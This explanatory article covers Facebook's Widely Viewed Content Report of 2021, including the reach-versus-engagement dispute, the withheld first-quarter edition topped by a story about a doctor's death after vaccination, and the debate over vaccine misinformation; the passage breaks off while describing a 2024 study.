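# Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report and the withheld edition of early 2021

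## Why Facebook began listing its most-viewed content, and what the first published report showed

The Widely Viewed Content Report is Facebook's quarterly list of the posts, links, web domains and Pages (public profiles of entities such as businesses, publishers and celebrities) that the most people in the United States saw in Feed. Feed is the ranked stream of posts people see when they open Facebook. The company published the first report on 18 August 2021 to rebut the claim that divisive political content dominated Feed. Two days later, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had held back an earlier edition covering January to March 2021. The most-viewed link in that edition was a news story about a doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook released that edition the next day.

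### CrowdTangle and the daily Top 10

The evidence behind the claim came from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook bought in 2016 and later closed. It let outsiders look up the engagement on public posts, meaning their likes and other reactions, comments and shares. It did not show how many people had seen a post. In July 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, started a Twitter account, Facebook's Top 10, which used CrowdTangle to list each day's top ten "link posts" by American Pages. Roose described these in The Business of Business' *Crowdtangle data was a window into how Facebook works* as posts with a link to a site outside Facebook, ranked by reactions, shares and comments.

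In the list for 13 July 2021, which Nieman Lab reproduced, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro held four of the ten places. The evangelist Franklin Graham, the group ForAmerica and Fox News held three more, and the liberal economist Robert Reich came tenth. The lists looked similar on most days. Perrigo (2021) wrote in *Facebook Really Wants You To Believe Clickbait Memes Are More Popular Than Ben Shapiro* that many academics, lawmakers and regulators took them as near-daily evidence that Facebook was systematically amplifying right-wing content and misinformation.

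Amplification is a bigger claim than popularity, though. It means that the ranking system gives content more distribution than it would get under some stated alternative, such as a chronological feed. A list of the day's most-liked links includes no such comparison. It can show that Shapiro's followers reacted in large numbers, but not whether Facebook's ranking had pushed the posts to them.

John Hegeman, then Facebook's head of Feed, replied to Roose in July 2020 that the Pages in the lists had passionate followers, but that their posts made up a tiny share of what most people saw. In tweets collected in Search Engine Journal's *Facebook: Most-Liked Posts Are Not the Most Viewed*, Hegeman argued that reach, the number of different people who saw something, was the better measure. Business Insider's *Conservative outlets regularly have the top-performing posts on Facebook* (2020) gives the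 comparison Hegeman released to support this, which covered a single day, 5 July. The leaders by engagement were Franklin Graham, Shapiro, Breitbart, ForAmerica and CNN, while the leaders by reach were the Los Angeles Times, MSNBC, Ranker, BuzzFeed and ABC News.

The two lists contrast strikingly, but they rank different things as well as using different metrics. Hegeman's reach figure for a link counted everyone who saw it, no matter who posted it, while Roose ranked individual posts from Pages. An article that thousands of people shared separately would move up Hegeman's list but might never appear on Roose's.

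A week after the November 2020 presidential election, Facebook made the argument at greater length in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (Schultz 2020), which put political content at about 6% of what Americans saw on the site. Alex Schultz, the company's vice president of analytics, distrusted engagement lists because the ranking models also use other signals, such as surveys that ask people whether a post was worth their time, and because posts from Pages are only a minority of what circulates. When he counted engagement on all of a Page's posts, not only those with links, Joe Biden, Occupy Democrats and Donald Trump entered the top ten and Shapiro dropped out. Schultz also published reach lists for one week before the election, and described the whole exercise as a rough analysis.

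Outsiders could not check any of this, because only Facebook's staff had the reach data. The nearest thing to a test was a small study in 2020, when a Nieman Lab writer looked at the feeds of 173 people. The resulting list of most-seen publishers fell somewhere between Facebook's reach list and Roose's, with partisan outlets among the mainstream ones at the top.

### The dispute inside the company

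In a column of 14 July 2021, which Nieman Lab summarised, Roose explained why Facebook had not answered him by publishing reach data. Before the 2020 election, executives had met to discuss the Top 10 account, confirmed that its lists were accurate, and considered starting a rival account with more balanced lists. Several proposed adding reach data to CrowdTangle, hoping reporters would cite it instead. Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's chief executive, replied by email that his team had already tested such a feature and found that false and misleading news stories rose to the top of those lists too. "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view," he wrote.

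That email, from an insider who had seen the data, shows that at least some people at Facebook already knew a ranking by reach could also embarrass the company. It does not show how often false stories led the test lists, or over what period the team had ranked them.

Other executives wanted Facebook to publish carefully curated reports and stop giving outsiders the tools to find things for themselves, and they prevailed. Facebook split up the CrowdTangle team. In Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*, its spokesman Joe Osborne defended the step as a way to integrate the tool better with the staff who worked on transparency. But current and former employees told Roose that executives worried more about the perception that Facebook amplified harmful content than about finding out whether it did. Brian Boland, a vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle and argued for openness, had left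 the year before, partly over this disagreement.

### Views, viewers and reach

The *Widely Viewed Content Report*, published five weeks after Roose's column, uses two counts. A content view is one appearance of a piece of content in someone's Feed, whether or not the person reads or clicks it. A content viewer is one account that saw the content at least once in the quarter. In an example from its companion guide, a person who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views and one viewer.

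Facebook's original definition of a view set no minimum time. Content had to be visible and "present long enough to be seen", according to the wording Social Media Today quoted at the launch. The present guide requires content to cover at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. Facebook had adopted that threshold by the edition on July to September 2021, when Social Media Today quoted it. The threshold is low enough that people meet it many times over by scrolling.

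Content viewers are Facebook's estimate of reach. Impressions are the total number of times something was shown, repeats included, so they correspond to content views. Hegeman's tweets had treated reach and impressions as the same thing, and several news reports in August 2021 printed the viewer figures as "views", but the choice between them can reorder a list. Suppose 50 million people come across a recipe site once in a quarter, and 5 million people see links to a political site every day. The recipe site has ten times the reach. The political site has about nine times the impressions. The report's top-20 lists rank by viewers, so the recipe site would win. (The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) later tested how much this matters in practice.)

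The way Facebook counted link views also shaped the first lists. Until early 2022, it counted a view of a link whenever someone saw a post with that link in its text, even if the post showed no preview of the linked page and the reader didn't notice the link.

### The second-quarter edition

The edition of 18 August covered what viewers in the United States saw in Feed from April to June 2021. It excluded advertisements but included posts that Facebook recommended in units such as "Suggested for You". It consisted mainly of four top-20 lists, covering domains, links, Pages and posts, along with figures on the overall composition of Feed.

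The post lists covered only public content, even though so much sharing on Facebook happens between friends. When a Recode reporter asked about this on the press call for Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2021), released the same day, Guy Rosen, vice president of integrity, answered that private sharing was highly sensitive. He also clarified that when someone reshares a public post to friends only, the views of the reshare count towards the original, and that a news link posted to friends counts in the link and domain lists. Some early coverage missed this clarification.

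Anna Stepanov, the director of product management who presented the report, highlighted its main figures in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*. Friends and family accounted for 57% of the posts people saw. Posts with links received less than 13% of content views. The most-viewed news domains, led by mainstream outlets, received 0.31% of all content views.

The 57% figure reflects who put a post in front of the viewer, who was not always the person or Page that made it. Perrigo asked whether a post from a Page the user did not follow would count as a post from a friend if a friend had engaged with it, and got no immediate answer. Groups supplied another 19.3% and followed Pages 14.3%. The 0.31% is the share of only the five news sites in the top 20 domains: ABC, NBC, CBS, CNN and the British Daily Mail. It leaves out every smaller outlet, partisan or otherwise, so it is not the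 share of all news in Feed.

Search Engine Journal's *Facebook's First-Ever Report On Most Viewed Content* printed the top entries from three of the lists. The numbers are content viewers, in millions.

| Rank | Domains | Links | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YouTube, 181.3 | Player Alumni Resources (former Green Bay Packers), 87.2 | UNICEF, 153.2 |
| 2 | Amazon, 134.6 | Pure Hemp Shop (CBD products), 72.1 | Kitchen Fun With My 3 Sons, 112.3 |
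| 3 | UNICEF, 134.4 | UNICEF on COVID-19 in India, 62.7 | Sassy Media, 109.5 |
| 4 | GoFundMe, 124.8 | My Incredible Recipes, 58.9 | The Dodo (animal stories), 104.5 |
| 5 | Twitter, 116.1 | Reppn for Christ (Christian clothing), 51.6 | LADbible, 104.4 |

The most-viewed post was a year-old image that asked people for the first three words they saw in a jumble of letters. More than 80 million people saw it, according to the NPR story *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it's rife with disinformation*, published by WHYY. Other posts asked people over 30 to share pictures in which they looked young, or asked whether sugar goes in spaghetti. Fifteen of the top 20 posts were plain text. The third-ranked post was no longer available because its owner had changed its privacy setting, Stepanov said on the call.

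Engadget pointed out that none of the commentators from Roose's lists appeared. The closest match was the subscription page of The Epoch Times, a right-wing newspaper. Gizmodo's *Facebook Releases Shelved Transparency Report on Its Most Popular Posts* noted that the page was among the ten most-viewed links.

On the call, a reporter from Politico asked whether the report was an attempt to push back on the idea that right-wing news dominated Facebook. Stepanov said it was not a commentary on any type of content. Rosen then said that the narrative that had emerged from CrowdTangle data was "quite simply wrong", and that the new report accurately represented people's experiences on the platform. Rosen also said that the vast majority of widely viewed COVID-19 content in the quarter came from authoritative sources such as UNICEF and the World Health Organization. When a reporter asked what share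 of views went to COVID-19 misinformation, Rosen had no figure and said the language and content were changing too fast to define and measure it. UNICEF's high ranking reflected Facebook's actions as much as its users' behavior, because the company was promoting UNICEF's pandemic information at the time.

### The reception, 18 to 20 August

Most of the first readers wanted to know why a firm that hires out retired Packers players topped the list. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported in *I read Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report. It's really strange* (2021), on the blog My heart's in Accra, that the firm's own Page had only 4,109 followers. Zuckerman first guessed that advertising or Facebook's recommendations were responsible, but Roose found a better explanation the same day. Chris Jacke, a former Packers placekicker, put the link in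 every post on a Page with some 121,000 followers, and the posts were designed to attract comments. The most successful, which showed several cans of soda and asked what people call them, drew 2.3 million comments. The CBD shop reached second place the same way, through the Page of Jaleel White, who played Steve Urkel in the sitcom *Family Matters*.

So the 87.2 million people had each seen at least one of the dozens of posts to which Jacke had attached a web address. The soda question was the most successful of these posts. Under the counting rule of the time, their combined audience made the address the most-viewed link on Facebook. Roose suggested that Facebook had accidentally published a list of its most prolific affiliate-marketing spammers. Will Oremus of The Washington Post compared the result to a junk-mail folder. Ryan Peters, a Facebook spokesman, told Oremus that it showed anyone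 with compelling content could reach a wide audience. Warzel called that answer hilarious in *What Happens on Facebook*. Vice's article made the point stated in its headline, *Facebook: We Show People Completely Random Garbage, Not Nazi Stuff*.

Charlie Warzel, a technology writer, was more willing than most to believe the lists, because the feeds people had let Warzel access for earlier reporting were full of the same kind of recycled, forgettable memes. But Warzel objected that views don't measure where people lingered or clicked, so posts with links could make up under 13% of views and still take up most of the time people spend on Facebook.

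Others thought the design of the ranking favoured bland material. Boland, who called the report a PR stunt, said in a tweet quoted in Marketing Brew's *Facebook's report on its most viewed content draws skepticism* that adding up three months of data favours persistent content over content that spikes. Ranking by number of viewers also favours bland material, since it rewards whatever Facebook can show to almost anybody once. Rebekah Tromble, who directs the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics at George Washington University, complained in WIRED's *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing on Facebook* (2021) that the company had not justified covering only public posts, leaving out anything seen inside groups or on Pages themselves, and stopping at 20 entries. Zuckerman called the report "transparency theatre" and thought the cut-off was a fatal flaw, because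 13 of the 20 domains were sites like YouTube and Google, where a link could lead to anything. A list of a thousand might have let researchers compare CNN with the right-wing podcaster Dan Bongino.

Facebook's case for measuring reach is still reasonable. Counting who saw a post is the direct way to measure what people see, while engagement counts only the minority who react. *Facebook Report Undermines NY Times Attacks on Conservative Content*, from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, added that a headline in Feed often tells people all they want to know, so a news item can inform them without a click. Roose fairly replied that the report contained no reach data for the link posts that the Top 10 account ranked, so nobody could compare the two measures. NewsBusters quoted his reply and conceded the point.

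The lists also cast doubt on Schultz's unqualified statement that engagement does not predict reach. By NewsBusters' count, all but two of the 20 most-seen posts had more than a million interactions. That is partly because a post seen by 60 million people will collect reactions, but these posts were also written to attract them. The plain-text ones could never have appeared in Roose's lists, which included only posts with links. The two rankings may have differed as much because they included different kinds of posts as because one measured reach and the other engagement.

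Boland's point about the calendar suggested that quarterly rankings put news stories at a disadvantage, because a news story usually spreads for only a day or two and has to compete with memes that circulate for months. Nobody outside Facebook could yet check this against the edition it had held back, in which a news story ranked first.

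## The withheld report on January to March 2021

On 18 August 2021, nobody at Facebook mentioned that an earlier edition existed. According to Facebook's transcript of that day's press call, Guy Rosen introduced the second-quarter edition as "the first in a series of reports", and Anna Stepanov called it "our first widely viewed content report". In its announcement that day, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021), Facebook promised meaningful data "even if the data shows areas where we need to do better". The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Facebook Shelved an Earlier 'Widely Viewed Content' Report Because It Looked Bad*, noted that readers had been puzzled that the series started with April to June rather than January.

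On Friday 20 August, Davey Alba and Ryan Mac of The New York Times reported that Facebook had prepared an edition covering January to March and then shelved it. The Qatar Tribune reprinted their story. On Saturday 21 August, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone defended the decision in a Twitter thread and posted a link to the document. The link later expired, but Hendrix (2021) had put a copy online two days after Stone's thread, in *Document: Q1 2021 Facebook Content Transparency Report*.

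### What the emails showed

Alba and Mac had a copy of the shelved edition and internal emails sent by executives. According to the emails, the edition was close to publication when some executives, including Alex Schultz, debated whether it would cause a public relations problem. The company then decided not to publish it. Schultz, who had made Facebook's public case for measuring reach, was by then also its chief marketing officer. Stone told the Times that Schultz had favoured releasing the edition but eventually agreed with the recommendation to hold off.

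Stone's statement doesn't contradict the emails, since someone can take part in a debate about bad publicity and still argue for publishing. But it doesn't identify who made the recommendation. Alba and Mac paraphrased the emails without quoting them, named no executive except Schultz and gave no date for the decision. The claim that Facebook held the edition back because it "would look bad for the company" is therefore the reporters' summary of messages the public has not seen.

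The Washington Post gave a similar account on 21 August, in a story that ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Facebook says post that cast doubt on coronavirus vaccine among the most popular* (2021). A person familiar with the company's thinking described months of debate about whether releasing particular figures would help or hurt Facebook's image, and told the Post that the company had often held back from investigating information that appeared negative.

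The Post's story also gave a different origin for the project. Biden administration officials had repeatedly asked for data on misinformation, and as they pressed harder, Facebook planned a report on the 100 most popular pieces of content. The lists in both 2021 editions have 20 entries. Roose, by contrast, thought the report was aimed at his Top 10 account. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook "transparency report" turns out to be anything but* (2021), he said executives had made pushing back on his lists an urgent priority. The two explanations could both be true, and Facebook gave the Times no reason for starting the report.

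### What the first-quarter edition contained

The most-viewed link from January to March, with 53,815,255 content viewers, was to a news story about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The South Florida Sun Sentinel wrote the story, and the link led to the Chicago Tribune's republished version. Six of the top 20 links led to UNICEF. The 13th led to a Washington Post story about the phone call in which Donald Trump pressed Georgia's secretary of state to find enough votes to overturn the presidential result there.

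The other awkward entry was on the list of Pages, where "Trending World", run by The Epoch Times, ranked 19th with 81.4 million viewers, just behind Fox News with 81.7 million. Alba and Mac described The Epoch Times as having promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory and misleading claims of voter fraud. Facebook had barred the newspaper from advertising for repeatedly breaking the rules on political ads. The report excludes advertisements, so the Page came close to Fox News's reach through unpaid posts alone.

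The doctor's story and the Georgia story both dated from January, and both stayed in the top 20 for the whole quarter. So although three-month totals tend to favour persistent content, as Boland pointed out, a big enough news story can overcome that tendency. Competition was also weaker that winter. With 53.8 million viewers, the doctor's story would have ranked only fifth among the second quarter's links, behind the Packers firm, the CBD shop, a UNICEF page and a recipe site.

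The table compares the two editions. Social Media Today published the second-quarter figure for posts with links, and the trade publication MediaPost published the one for ABC News.

| | January to March 2021 (withheld) | April to June 2021 (published) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content views on posts with links | 14.63% | 12.9% |
| Share of content views from news sites in the top 20 domains | 0.81% | 0.31% |
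| Highest-ranked news site | The Washington Post, 5th, 116.3 million viewers | ABC News, 10th, 88.1 million viewers |
| Most-viewed link | Chicago Tribune story on the doctor's death, 53.8 million viewers | Player Alumni Resources, 87.2 million viewers |
| Highest-profile entry for The Epoch Times | "Trending World" Page, 81.4 million viewers | Subscription link, 44.2 million viewers |

The published edition was clearly more flattering at the top of the link list, as critics charged. Its top link, to a firm that hires out retired football players, made Facebook look foolish. The top link in the withheld edition had a headline connecting a vaccine with a death. In the middle of a vaccination campaign, that would have supported the accusation that the company most wanted to refute.

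Further down, the difference is smaller. The share of views going to the listed news sites was more than twice as high in the first quarter, but that figure changes sharply whenever a news site enters or leaves the top 20. The quarter included the attack on the Capitol, a change of president and an impeachment trial, so people would probably have shared more news whatever Facebook did. More news was not necessarily bad for the company. The Washington Post ranked fifth among all domains, which would have supported Facebook's argument, made for a year by then, that mainstream outlets had the widest reach.

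Alba and Mac wrote that The Epoch Times's subscription link was about half as popular as the Page Trending World had been. That comparison can't show that the newspaper's audience shrank, because a Page's figure counts everyone who saw any of its posts during the quarter, while a link's figure counts only those who saw one web address. The newspaper was prominent in both the shelved and published editions. Alba and Mac also reported that most of the top links in both were nonpolitical.

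Rosen's claim on the press call about authoritative sources and COVID-19 would have been harder to make if both editions had been public. His prepared remarks limited the claim to the second quarter, but Facebook's transcript shows that he repeated it without that limit when answering a question later in the call. The claim may also have held for the first quarter if one counts links, since that quarter's list included six from UNICEF, but readers would have seen the doctor's story at the top of the list.

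So one entry accounts for most of the difference in how the two editions looked. Facebook could get the better picture without altering any figures, just by seeing one quarter's results before deciding whether to start the series there.

### "Cleaning up our house"

Before the story ran, Stone told the Times that Facebook had considered publishing the report earlier, "but since we knew the attention it would garner", there were "fixes to the system we wanted to make". In Saturday's thread, he called these "key fixes". He also admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company" and said criticism for this was "not unfair".

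In the tweets that Verdict reproduced, Stone began by acknowledging that people were criticising Facebook for holding a report until it was more favourable. He spent several tweets on whether the doctor's story counted as misinformation. He also pointed to "slight differences" between the two editions, according to Gizmodo, and hoped for more progress in the third quarter. Stone said Facebook was releasing the first-quarter edition because of the interest in it, and conceded, "It's not gleaming, but we're trying to make progress."

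Stone identified only one of the fixes, telling The Washington Post that it involved a technical bug and declining to elaborate. Gizmodo asked Facebook about the fixes and got no immediate reply. Its reporter compared the editions and found that the wording differed, but the formats were nearly identical and both presented the data in the same way. Meta, as the company is now called, publishes a companion guide alongside the reports. The guide describes a later change in how the company counts link views but does not mention the 2021 fixes.

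The word "system" is ambiguous. Stone may have meant the software that counts views, in which case the fixes would have corrected the report's figures, or Feed itself, in which case they would have changed what people saw. Columbia Journalism Review took him to mean the counting. But talk of cleaning a house and hoping for progress next quarter fits Feed better, because "progress" is an odd word for correcting a count of past views. The meaning affects how to judge the delay, since an error in the figures is a good reason to hold a report, while wanting Feed to look better before outsiders see the figures is much the same as the public relations motive that the Times reported.

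The documents contain one possible sign of a change in method. The withheld edition lists bit.ly among its top domains. Bit.ly is a link shortener, which replaces a long web address with a short one, so a view credited to it doesn't show which site the link led to. *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021) names all 20 domains in the published edition, and bit.ly is not among them. Meta's guide now excludes link shorteners and applies that rule to both early and later editions.

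Facebook may therefore have introduced the rule between the two editions. But the guide doesn't say when the rule began, and bit.ly could have dropped out of the top 20 without it. Even if the rule was one of Stone's fixes, removing a shortener from the list of domains would have left the doctor's story at the top of the list of links.

The public relations account and the fixes account can both be true of the delay. According to Stone's statement to the Times, Facebook wanted the fixes because of the attention it expected. The emails, as Alba and Mac described them, do not rule out a bug, and a company worried about embarrassment has good reason to check its work. The correspondence that reached the Times may also have left out messages between the engineers.

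The fixes explain much less about what Facebook did next. It moved on to the next quarter, called that edition the first, and released the earlier one only after a newspaper had obtained a copy. One would expect a company that held a report for corrections to release it once corrected. Stone gave no warning in WHYY's *Facebook's most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*, or in the Gizmodo and Verdict stories, that the figures he was releasing were wrong. He would probably have said so if the bug had seriously distorted them.

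### The reaction to the withholding

Brian Boland, the former vice president who had called the published edition a PR stunt, told the Times that nobody could trust a report "curated by a company and designed to combat a press narrative", and that it was up to regulators and government officials to bring transparency. Boland had left Facebook in November 2020, according to Truth or Fiction, before the quarter began, and so did not witness the decision to withhold the report. Boland objected to any arrangement in which the company chooses what to disclose, and the shelved edition was a good example of the risk.

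In written testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee, Boland later described growing concern about the role of Facebook and other platforms in driving misinformation and extremism (*Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland*, 2022).

Publishers were angrier. Pedigo (2021), in *Seeing through Facebook's transparency report*, wrote for Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members compete with Facebook for advertising, and compared Facebook's conduct to a game of three-card monte. The piece's best point was its response to Stone's metaphor of tidying up for company. By "company," Stone meant the people who would study the report. Pedigo argued that untold numbers of other guests, Facebook's users, had already encountered the mess by the time Facebook tidied up.

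The commentary in Columbia Journalism Review described it as suspicious that "the only post that got removed" was one popular with anti-vaccine groups. This is inaccurate, because Facebook had withheld a whole edition and published another about different months, rather than deleting one entry from a list. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told the magazine that the published report looked like a PR effort and not serious research, partly because it left out links people shared from private accounts. Rosen, however, had said on the press call that views of those links did count.

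Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society argued in the same article that by stressing how small a share of views even the most popular content received, Facebook was resisting the idea that it was a mass medium with broad effects on politics or public health. The withheld edition shows that a small share is poor reassurance, because an article can make up a negligible part of what appears in Feed and still reach almost 54 million accounts.

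Pixel Envy wondered whether Facebook would now scrap the series, since another edition could bring another round of bad press. It did not.

### The White House and the demand for reach data

The article at the top of the withheld list would have been awkward for Facebook at any time in 2021, but especially by August, because the company had spent the previous month in a public dispute with the White House over vaccine misinformation.

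The dispute became public on 15 July, when Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory that treated health misinformation as an urgent public health crisis. He presented it at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Surgeon General Dr. Vivek H. Murthy*, 2021). Press secretary Jen Psaki called on Facebook to publish data on vaccine misinformation. The Daily Signal's *White House Working With Facebook to Flag 'Disinformation,' Psaki Says* quotes her asking for "not just engagement, but the reach of the misinformation" and the audience it was reaching. Facebook itself had been telling journalists for a year that reach was the measure that mattered.

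The next day, a reporter asked President Joe Biden for his message to social media platforms. "They're killing people," Biden replied (Tech Policy Press, *Is Facebook Killing People?*). Rosen responded on 17 July with a post titled "Moving Past the Finger Pointing" (Bernoff, *Biden claimed Facebook is killing people. Facebook's response missed the point*). The administration had missed its target of vaccinating 70% of the country by 4 July, and Rosen wrote that "Facebook is not the reason this goal was missed" (quoted in Time).

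By Monday 19 July the administration had softened its message. Biden explained that he had meant a small group of people who were posting false information, according to remarks collected in AllSides' *Biden Says Facebook Isn't Killing People*. Psaki said that the administration was at war with the virus and not in "a war or a battle with Facebook", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, July 19, 2021* (2021).

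Rosen's post cited a survey, run with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland, in which vaccine acceptance among American Facebook users had risen by 10 to 15 points since January. It did not give the reach figures. On the August press call he again argued that outcomes like vaccine acceptance were the right thing to measure. Such outcomes do matter more than views, but a survey of attitudes can't separate Facebook's influence from everything else that changed people's minds that year, and acceptance could have risen despite what some users saw in Feed.

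Officials also asked Facebook privately for more data than it gave them. The Anchorage Daily News reported that Facebook at first wanted to share only data that made it look good, such as its removal of 20 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation. Andy Slavitt, a former senior White House pandemic adviser, complained that the company "wouldn't provide meaningful data". The Post's source said people inside Facebook feared after Biden's remark that the narrative was getting out of control.

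Neither newspaper reported when Facebook decided to shelve the edition, so it is unclear whether this dispute was the cause. An edition on January to March could well have been nearing release before July. If Facebook shelved it then, the public quarrel didn't cause the decision, though it made the decision harder to reverse. The private requests for data had gone on for months and may have influenced executives from the start.

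On 23 August the White House criticized Facebook over the withheld edition. "Facebook still refuses to be straightforward about how much misinformation is circulating," its spokesman Michael Gwin told Axios, in a statement that The Western Journal reprinted in *White House Attacks After Facebook OKs Story of Doctor Dying After COVID Vaccine*. Releasing the edition on time would not have met that complaint, because a list of the 20 most-viewed links can't show how much misinformation circulates. But officials could have learned in the spring that the most widely seen link on Facebook was a story about a death after vaccination, and they could then have argued with the company about whether a story like that was misinformation.

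## The story of the doctor's death and the dispute over misinformation

The doctor was Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician with a practice at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach. He received his first dose of the Pfizer vaccine on 18 December 2020. Three days later he noticed pinpoint spots of bleeding on his hands and feet. Doctors diagnosed immune thrombocytopenia (ITP), a disorder in which the immune system attacks the platelets that let blood clot. He died of a brain hemorrhage on 3 January. His wife, Heidi Neckelmann, described the illness in a Facebook post, and reporters wrote about it. The New York Times covered the case on 12 January in *Doctor’s Death After Covid Vaccine Is Being Investigated* (Grady and Mazzei, 2021).

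The South Florida Sun Sentinel's headline, which the Chicago Tribune kept, began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and ended "CDC is investigating why". The article said that nobody had found a link between the shot and the death, but it also called this "possibly the nation's first death linked to the vaccine", a phrase that UnHerd, a British opinion site, singled out. The headline didn't state a cause, but the word "healthy" made other explanations seem unlikely. People who saw only the headline in Feed learned that the doctor died after the shot, but not that nobody had found a link.

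In April the Miami-Dade medical examiner concluded that Michael had died of complications of ITP and classed the death as natural. The Associated Press' *Coroner* (2021) quoted an official as saying there was "no medical certainty" that the shot had caused the disorder. But the examiners did not rule out the vaccine. According to the Miami Herald's *Miami Beach doctor died of natural causes after getting vaccine*, they found no infection, immune deficiency or cancer that could have set off the disorder. They reasoned that "it is likely that vaccination could also trigger ITP", but noted how hard it is to prove this in a single case. Pfizer said it did not believe there was any direct connection. In August the Financial Gazette's *Covid* went further than the examiners, stating that the death had no link to a vaccine.

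### Who spread the link

Many outlets covered the death, but the Chicago Tribune's version drew the most attention on Facebook. The Times used CrowdTangle to see who had helped spread it, and the Qatar Tribune carried its findings. Six of the top 20 sharers were public Pages that regularly posted anti-vaccination content. Others included Filipino Pages supporting President Rodrigo Duterte, a pro-Israel group and a Page called "Just the Facts". Many commenters questioned the vaccines' safety.

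Anti-vaccine activists clearly used the story, but CrowdTangle could not show whether they gave it most of its audience, because it did not measure how many people each sharer reached or what friends sent one another privately. Stories of this kind were also popular generally. According to WHYY, NPR found in March that on almost half the days of 2021 so far, a story about someone dying after a vaccination was among the most popular vaccine-related articles on social media. The Tribune link topped that list.

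The Tribune added the examiner's conclusion to its page in April. The Times reported that far fewer people on Facebook saw the update, but did not give a figure.

### Whether the article was misinformation

Verdict said the link led to "an article spreading Covid-19 vaccine misinformation". The Financial Gazette made the more defensible charge that the story's wide circulation showed how easily anti-vaccination content could spread on Facebook. That can be true even when an article is accurate, since activists can use real deaths to frighten people.

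NPR's reporter judged the article factual. Experts on online platforms told NPR that such stories don't break the rules against false information, but that anti-vaccination advocates often use them to advance misleading narratives. Fact-checkers also had trouble with the case. Snopes acknowledged a legitimate scientific debate in *Did COVID-19 Vaccination Cause Dr. Gregory Michael’s Death?* (2021). Logically Facts, another fact-checking organisation, rated "misleading" a passage saying that it was too early to know the vaccine's role but that Michael seemed to have been in good health. Both statements matched what officials and the family were saying, so Logically Facts was presumably objecting to the impression they gave together.

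Andy Stone used this difficulty to defend Facebook. He pointed out that the Times had also covered the death and, unlike the Tribune, had not added an update when the cause came out. He asked whether it would have been right to remove the Times story as COVID misinformation and answered, "Of course not," adding that nobody was suggesting it.

That is a good argument against removal, but Facebook had milder options, such as adding a label or showing a post to fewer people. The comparison also leaves out the headlines. The Times reported in its headline that officials were investigating the death, and in the line beneath that it was not yet known whether the shot was linked to the illness. The Tribune's headline had no such line, and most people saw only the headline.

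UnHerd criticised Facebook from the opposite direction, arguing that executives had panicked at the thought of being accused of spreading misinformation and had buried their report over a story from a credible mainstream source. It welcomed Stone's approving quotation from a Harper's essay by Joe Bernstein, who thought people used the word "misinformation" so casually that it had become almost meaningless. UnHerd's account of the motive fits the emails the Times described. Facebook buried a list with the story at the top, but the story itself stayed on the site, where tens of millions of people saw it.

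Much of this disagreement is about whether misinformation has to be false. The Surgeon General's advisory of July 2021 defined it broadly to include information that was false or misleading by the best evidence then available. A headline made entirely of true statements could meet that definition, though it could not easily break Facebook's rules.

### Facebook's rules on vaccine claims

The DC Office of the Attorney General (2024) reconstructed those rules after investigating whether the company had described them honestly to users. From March 2020, Facebook removed false claims about COVID-19 that could contribute to imminent physical harm. It sent other doubtful claims to outside fact-checkers. If they rated a post false, Facebook added a warning label and reduced its distribution. Software then looked for copies of the claim and treated them the same way, according to Facebook's *Taking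 action to combat COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021).

In December 2020 Facebook extended its policy of removing false claims to those about COVID-19 vaccines. It had only made false claims about other vaccines less visible (MPR News, *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines*, 2020). An entry dated 8 February 2021 in Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) added more claims to the list, including that vaccines are toxic or dangerous. PolitiFact reported that the full list also covered posts saying that the vaccines "kill or seriously harm people".

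Under the longer list, Facebook could have removed a post stating that the vaccine had killed Michael, but not a report that he had died two weeks after receiving it and that the CDC was investigating, because both of those statements were true. According to NPR, Facebook held that letting people discuss possible risks worked better than banning the subject.

The company also had a practical reason for caution. The February list banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, but on 26 May Rosen announced that Facebook would stop removing it, citing continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. Michael's death was also under investigation throughout the first quarter.

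Facebook had a measure for material that was alarming but not false. On its policy page, the company promised to reduce the distribution of content that broke no rule but might present "misleading or sensationalized information" likely to discourage vaccination. Staff sorted such content into four tiers and put alarmist material in the highest. A Facebook executive called it "often-true content" in an email to the White House adviser Andy Slavitt and said the company was working to reduce its virality. The commentary site Public printed part of the email. The attorney general did not say whether Facebook had applied this measure to the Tribune link, which reached nearly 54 million people.

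Users' idea of misinformation was broader than what Facebook's removal rules covered. People whom Facebook's researchers asked about it in February 2021 described both outright falsehoods and a "gray area" in which someone offers a fact but leaves out key context. The attorney general faulted the company for never explaining to users how it distinguished false content from misleading content, but took no position on where it should have drawn the line. The critics who called the Tribune story misinformation were therefore using the word much as Facebook's users did.

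### Estimating the effect on vaccination

The definition matters less if such stories changed few minds. The best evidence on this is a May 2024 study in Science by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, which covers the same three months as the withheld edition. They defined a link's impact as a combination of how much it influences a person who sees it and how many people see it.

They measured influence in two survey experiments, which VaccineNation, a site about vaccines, described. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Participants reported how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing the post. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, though the effect varied a lot between items.

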